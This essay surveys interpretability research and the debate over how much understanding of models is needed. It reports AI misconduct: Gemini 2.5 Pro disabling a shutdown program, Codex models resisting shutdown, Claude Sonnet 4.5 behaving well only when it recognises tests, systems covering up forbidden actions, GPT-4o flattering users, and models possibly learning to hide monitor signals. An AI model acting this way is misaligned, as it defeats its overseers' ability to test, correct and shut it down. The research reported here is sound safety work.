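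The main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". The researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, then tested the highest-ranked ones on 40 new pairs. When about 200 neurons worked normally and all the others were fixed at their averages, the model kept almost all of its preference. When those 200 were fixed instead, it kept almost none. With a better method of estimating the effects, circuits made of neurons did as well as circuits of the same size made of autoencoder features.

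They also repeated the Dallas experiment and found small groups of neurons that represented steps in the reasoning, such as going from a city to its state. Changing these groups changed the answer. This agrees with Lindsey and colleagues' account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it doesn't rely on a replacement model, whose computations might differ from those of the original.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) more directly addresses the original complaint that neurons mean several things at once. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so Shone and Dunlap described each neuron by what it adds as well as by what activates it.

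One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, makes "John" more likely on both a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and a prompt asking for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by the subjects of these prompts, and an automatic description based on its inputs doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. We can't compare this directly with the 2–4% in Cammarata's audit, which counts poles the team didn't understand. A brief description of a neuron's effect also may not tell us when the neuron will activate. "Adds John" is a short and correct description of the John neuron, but predicting its activation would take a list of all the Johns it responds to.

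When the researchers moved a neuron's output to a different layer, it usually kept roughly the same meaning, so one description can apply across most of the model. They also tested the objection that facts are spread over too many neurons to read. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* uses individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose.

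### Where superposition might remain

If facts are spread over related neurons, a model can store more facts than it has neurons without giving any neuron an arbitrary set of meanings. For example, the same few hundred neurons for cities, countries and languages could help store thousands of facts. Superposition could still play a part in language models.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream needs much more compression because all the layers share it and it typically has fewer dimensions than a single MLP layer has neurons. Overlapping features in both places would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. She also cites a method that divides a model's weights into separate components. In the MLP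 layers, it found fewer active components than neurons, whereas one would expect more if the neurons were in superposition.

For a complete explanation, researchers who had a description of every neuron would still need to work out what the attention heads carry through the residual stream, perhaps with the help of autoencoders.

### How others responded

Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it benefits if people believe that neural networks are readable. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes talks between OpenAI and Goodfire, which it calls "Anthropic-backed". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the talks, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. These financial interests make outside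 tests more valuable, though they don't make the results wrong. Because Anthropic has a stake in Goodfire, even Shone and Dunlap's work isn't entirely independent of the company.

Cammarata's essay drew both enthusiasm and scepticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises several objections that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

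Potts spoke before the companion paper appeared. The paper's experiments support the claim about neurons, but they don't address the complaint about the underlying problems. Nanda's judgement also seems reasonable, because Arora and colleagues had already shown how useful neurons could be for tracing circuits.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's estimate of 90% are about different things, so they need not conflict. A neuron can have one main function even if nobody understands how the model uses it. By ARC's standard, labels for every neuron would not count as any understanding of the network until someone could derive the model's performance from them.

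Cammarata accepts part of this. He said that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news isn't a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. In the essay, he calls his position a working hypothesis.

### The length of a complete catalogue

Suppose that the optimistic view is right and ten words are enough to describe each pole. We can estimate how long the descriptions would be for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters. From the figures that inneratom-ai reports, it has about 1.3 million neurons, or 2.7 million poles. At 500 words to a page, the lengths are:

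| What the descriptions cover | Number | Words | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agreement circuit in Llama 3.1 8B | 200 | 2,000 | 4 |
| The neurons Gemma needs for one token | 286,000 | 2.9 million | 5,700 |
| Every pole in Gemma | 2.7 million | 27 million | 53,000 |

The complete catalogue would have about one word for every 1,000 parameters. That is much shorter than the straightforward explanation, but still about ten times the minimum length that Greenblatt's guess implies for a model of this size. A researcher wouldn't have to read all of it, only the entries for the neurons that matter to a particular question. For a narrow question, such as why the model chose "are" over "is", four pages might be enough.

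The middle row is more discouraging. To measure it, inneratom-ai tested 23 open models and found how many neurons each must keep on a token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary models, by factors of between 1.4 and 6.1. Accounting for everything that affects a prediction therefore means reading more neurons as models grow, even if each neuron stays equally clear.

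Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may be easier to describe, since each token uses only a few experts. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. When the researchers sorted the tokens with a simple clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't yet tried this on the model that Goodfire used, where the router's choice depends much less on the token itself. If sorting is why that model's neurons look selective, an explanation would have to include what the router does.

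A small share of unreadable neurons could also matter. If 2–4% of Gemma's poles could not be described, as in Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, that would be 53,000 to 106,000 poles, and some of them might be important.

The catalogue also leaves out how the neurons combine. When Llama3-8B does a subtraction, for example, a reader could know which numbers each heuristic neuron responds to and still be unable to predict the model's answer without knowing how strongly each neuron is active and how much it contributes. Even if every description is clear, the catalogue doesn't show whether the model uses a single general procedure or a bag of heuristics.

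### Families of neurons

Researchers could describe a large model's neurons more briefly if many of them followed a common pattern. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, called this one of the biggest hopes for understanding large models. Features often form families whose members differ in one respect, such as curve detectors for different angles. The weights between two families can follow the same pattern, so researchers may be able to describe many circuits together. Olah compared this to a large database, which people can understand despite its many entries because it is structured.

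His example from language models is a set of neurons that each respond to a certain token in a certain language. Suppose a model has such a neuron for 1,000 tokens in each of 50 languages. At ten words each, separate descriptions of these 50,000 neurons would take 500,000 words. The sentence "one neuron for each token in each language", with a list of the tokens and a list of the languages, would take little more than 1,000 words. This is close to what Kitcher meant by an argument pattern, because the sentence has two blanks and the lists specify what may fill them.

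How much shorter the description gets depends on how regular the family is. If 5% of the neurons were exceptions that each needed a ten-word description, those descriptions would add 25,000 words, far more than the rule and its lists. The whole account would still be about 19 times shorter than the original, but most of it would describe the exceptions.

Olah described the hope as extremely speculative, and most of his examples came from image models. He thought superposition was hiding similar structure in language models, because features overlap best with unrelated ones. If Cammarata is right that the neurons were never tangled, researchers should be able to look for families without first training an autoencoder. The 28 neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses for most of its addition are a small example, since a few periods account for all of them.

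But recursive generalization might also make families less regular. How a neuron generalizes from "iy" to "do it yourself" depends on accidents of English spelling, and a neighbouring neuron may generalize quite differently. Each could be easy to describe alone, but if they had no pattern in common, the catalogue would remain nearly as long as the list of neurons.

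## How much understanding is enough?

Whether a long catalogue of neurons is good enough depends on what people want to do with it. In the passage that testingthewaters quotes, Elhage and colleagues hoped to explain current safety problems, identify new ones and anticipate future ones. These aims call for different amounts of understanding. In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI publicly disagreed about how much understanding to pursue.

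### Why DeepMind's team changed course

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Progress towards that goal, including the team's own, had been disappointing. Sparse autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of going away, and backup components made ablation results hard to interpret. Most methods also struggled with what newer models do, such as reasoning at length in writing and using tools over many steps. The team calls full understanding one bet among several, and doesn't claim that it is impossible or that everyone should stop seeking it.

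The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, objective tests on current models that stand in for a longer-term goal. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers responded with steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations, or subtracting it, to change its behaviour. When they subtracted a list associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The best list came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

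Nobody had to know how Sonnet recognises tests to get this result, but interpreting the 8% does take some understanding. The list might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour. If so, subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team raises this possibility but doubts that it happened.

A proxy task can also test understanding directly. Researchers in one project suspected that training a model to reason mostly teaches it when to use abilities it already has, such as going back to correct a mistake. They let the original model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to go back. This combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The explanation fits in a sentence and covers many problems, although it doesn't describe any circuits.

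### What sparse autoencoders failed to improve

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mainly trying to reduce their errors without using more features at once. It came to think that it could learn little from these scores about whether the features were useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported a test on a more practical task, detecting harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model.

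A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. The researchers compared two kinds: a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations, and a probe that uses only a few of an autoencoder's features. They expected the second kind to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. They tested both on new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with a harmful request, and on harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capitals.

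The linear probe would rank a random harmful prompt from the unfamiliar set above a random harmless one about 99.9% of the time. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training examples. Around 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They imagined a researcher who tries several kinds of probe and keeps whichever does best on a validation set. Adding autoencoder probes to the options slightly lowered the average score on the final test. The researcher chose them for 14 tasks, but a probe that does best on the validation set can still do worse than others on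 new data. Autoencoder probes did not help on average when examples were scarce, when one answer was much more common than the other, or when some labels were wrong. They often did worse than ordinary probes when the test inputs differed from the training data.

The results don't show that the features are meaningless. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts, or that their autoencoders may have missed the right ones. The features also revealed that only the harmless examples in the data contained questions, and correcting this flaw probably helped the linear probe as well. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could reveal similar flaws. They write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results kept disappearing once they compared them with a strong enough simple method. The DeepMind team still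 considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but it made research on them a lower priority.

### The case for full understanding

Four days after the DeepMind announcement, Leo Gao (2025) defended the goal that DeepMind had dropped in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself rather than for OpenAI's interpretability team. He first argues that understanding the mechanism can distinguish hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, for example about whether a model is secretly working against its developers. He compares behavioural experiments to finding a bug by printing a few of a program's values at a time. Understanding the mechanism is more like using a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the whole program as it runs and can expose several false assumptions at once.

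Gao wants circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, as judged by causal scrubbing or a successor. He also wants feature descriptions good enough to replace the real activations without harming performance. He accepts that these tests have flaws, but thinks the field is far from exhausting their usefulness, because every existing method scores zero on the strictest ones. His weight-sparse transformers passed a weaker test. He hopes to build a readable model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-1, and to learn from it how to build a readable GPT-2.

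His second argument is that deep understanding is more likely to carry over to future models. Someone who knows why a software fix works can anticipate which changes would break it, unlike someone who changed settings until the software worked. This seems right about a given fix, but the evidence that mechanisms themselves carry over is mixed. Induction heads recur in many models, but the Clock and the waves in Llama's addition did not carry over so well. A thorough account of one model may therefore provide mainly methods and hypotheses for the next, where they must be tested again.

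A commenter on Gao's post questions whether full understanding is attainable. Someone who looks up only the details relevant to one question can't be certain of the answer without knowing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. If Gao would settle for answers that are just more reliable than those from other methods, the commenter sees little reason to call the goal ambitious instead of pragmatic. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying.

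### Anthropic's scan and its change of priorities

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The long-run aim was a test like a brain scan that would be very likely to find many kinds of fault, including tendencies to deceive or to seek power. Developers would scan a model, try to fix the faults they found and scan it again. Amodei was willing to bet strongly that this would work even for very advanced models within five to ten years.

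A scan doesn't need a full account of the mechanism, just as a doctor can find a tumour without knowing what every cell does. But Anthropic's interpretability team was still mainly pursuing such an account. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team had moved substantially over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also studies how models think at other levels of abstraction.

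One of his reasons is that reading what models write may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Another is that investigators need to find out why AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These reasons come from problems that have become urgent, and they would apply even if the original programme had been going well.

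Scepticism about the field's usefulness was already common. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies that networks ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study anyway, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He also argues that studying networks has improved them. For instance, the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model. Yet he concedes that he has no success story in safety. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering to its users, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used an analysis of the model's circuits to find or fix the problem.

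The Sonnet 4.5 case is closer to what Potts wanted, since work on a model's internals made a failed safety test useful again. But it is a success for steering more than for explanation. Whether that counts depends on the field's goal, which researchers have never agreed on. The goal could be accounts that people can follow, true scientific theories, or the ability to locate a fault, repair it and check that the repair broke nothing else. Meeting one of these goals does not guarantee meeting the others. An account that is easy to follow may fail as soon as someone intervenes on the network, and a true theory may not show how to repair anything.

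### Three purposes

It is easier to set a standard for an explanation once we know what someone will use it for.

| Purpose | Faithfulness | Completeness | Unification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause of one incident | It must identify something that really made the difference | It can leave out whatever made no difference | Needed only to prevent similar incidents |
| Monitor for a known problem | The signal must accompany the problem but need not cause it | It must cover the forms the problem takes | One signal should work in many situations |
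| Rule out any hidden problem | It must be right in rare cases, not just on average | It must explain or limit everything that could matter | It must cover far more inputs than anyone can check |

**Finding the cause of one incident.** The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown program, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The model was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

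This explanation identifies a change that stops the behaviour, though it isn't mechanistic. It doesn't quite establish that the model was only confused, since a model with a mild preference for staying on would also have obeyed a firm enough order. Researchers could test this by giving the model a similar conflict between instructions that didn't involve shutdown. If it ignored the competing instruction just as often, shutdown itself probably didn't matter. The explanation may also not apply to other models. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even after the same clarification.

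If a model doesn't write out its reasoning, investigators need another source of hypotheses. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which Opus believed it was being tested but didn't say so. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the describing model may make things up. This objection is serious if investigators treat the descriptions as explanations, but less serious if they use them as leads and check them in other ways, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did.

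Monitoring for a known problem depends on a signal that keeps working on unfamiliar inputs. The linear probe for harmful requests can be a good monitor even if the model never uses the direction the probe reads, just as a smoke alarm is useful even though smoke doesn't cause fires. A circuit that explained one harmful answer perfectly would be worse for this purpose if it missed the next jailbreak.

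Gao's worry about unexplained fixes applies here, because a monitor may stop working without warning. A commenter on his post adds that using a monitor's signal to improve a model can teach the model to hide it. The model can't easily hide the signal and remain dangerous if it has to represent a request as harmful in order to carry it out, but it could if the signal is only a by-product. So a monitor needs little explanation unless something pushes the model to evade it.

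Average scores are nearly useless for ruling out any hidden problem. Suppose that, in the earlier model whose loss rises from 2 to 12 when researchers ablate the part they are studying, this part also produces a dangerous behaviour on one prompt in a million. Suppose too that an explanation of the part is perfect on all other prompts but raises the loss to 12 on that one. The average loss rises by 10 ÷ 1,000,000, to 2.00001, so the explanation recovers 99.9999% of the loss. It easily passes Greenblatt's 90% standard, which required about 99.9%, even though it omits the dangerous behaviour.

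Finding a hidden problem takes much less understanding. Shone and Dunlap examined methods meant to make a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. They also compared each neuron in retrained models with the same neuron before retraining, which helped an auditor find behaviours the retraining had introduced. Explaining a difference between two models is a smaller task than explaining either one, but it can't reveal problems the original model already had.

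To rule problems out, researchers would have to explain the rest of the model or prove a limit on what it could do. Nobody can check every input, so they would need general arguments. Gross and colleagues did this for a model's accuracy on one small task. The claim that a model has no hidden problem of any kind is harder even to state, because a proof needs a definition of what counts as a problem. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking.

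Amodei's scan was meant to find most problems, which is a weaker aim than ruling them all out. But nobody can know what share of problems a scan finds without knowing how many there are. Developers can plant problems and count how many the scan detects, and Anthropic has run exercises of this kind. The result is informative only if the planted problems are as hard to find as natural ones. The DeepMind team points out that in one exercise, investigators had access to a dataset that included obviously suspicious training documents, so a good text search could help a lot in finding the problem.

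### Do the two camps disagree about understanding?

The camps mostly seem to agree about whether particular results show understanding, which suggests that they share an idea of what it is. The DeepMind team describes the Sonnet 4.5 result as an application, not a case of understanding, and says that this sort of steering uses a model's internals but isn't interpretability. Gao would presumably agree. Both camps also test explanations by predicting what an intervention will do, and both think current knowledge of large models is very incomplete.

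The DeepMind team and Gao differ over how much an incomplete explanation is worth. The DeepMind team thinks networks have some readable structure, which accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. It is content to explain the structure and either ignore the tail or find limits on its effects, a position that resembles Fleisher's defence of idealization. Gao wants to understand the tail too, since something in it could make a fix fail. Each standard suits some purposes. Knowing the main factors may be enough to explain why Gemini resisted shutdown, but it can't show that a model has no rare and dangerous behaviour.

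Most of the remaining disagreement is about what to work on. The DeepMind team wants results within about ten years and gives extra weight to work that would be useful within two to five, in case very powerful AI arrives soon. It also suspects that researchers are too fond of elegant problems. A critic in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replied that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and that asking for a use in advance steers people away from such discoveries. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps.

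The two programmes could still converge. The DeepMind team writes that it would welcome a complex method from ambitious research if it demonstrably worked on an important task. To meet that standard, Gao's debugger would have to find faults that simpler methods miss. Researchers could test this by planting such faults in a model.
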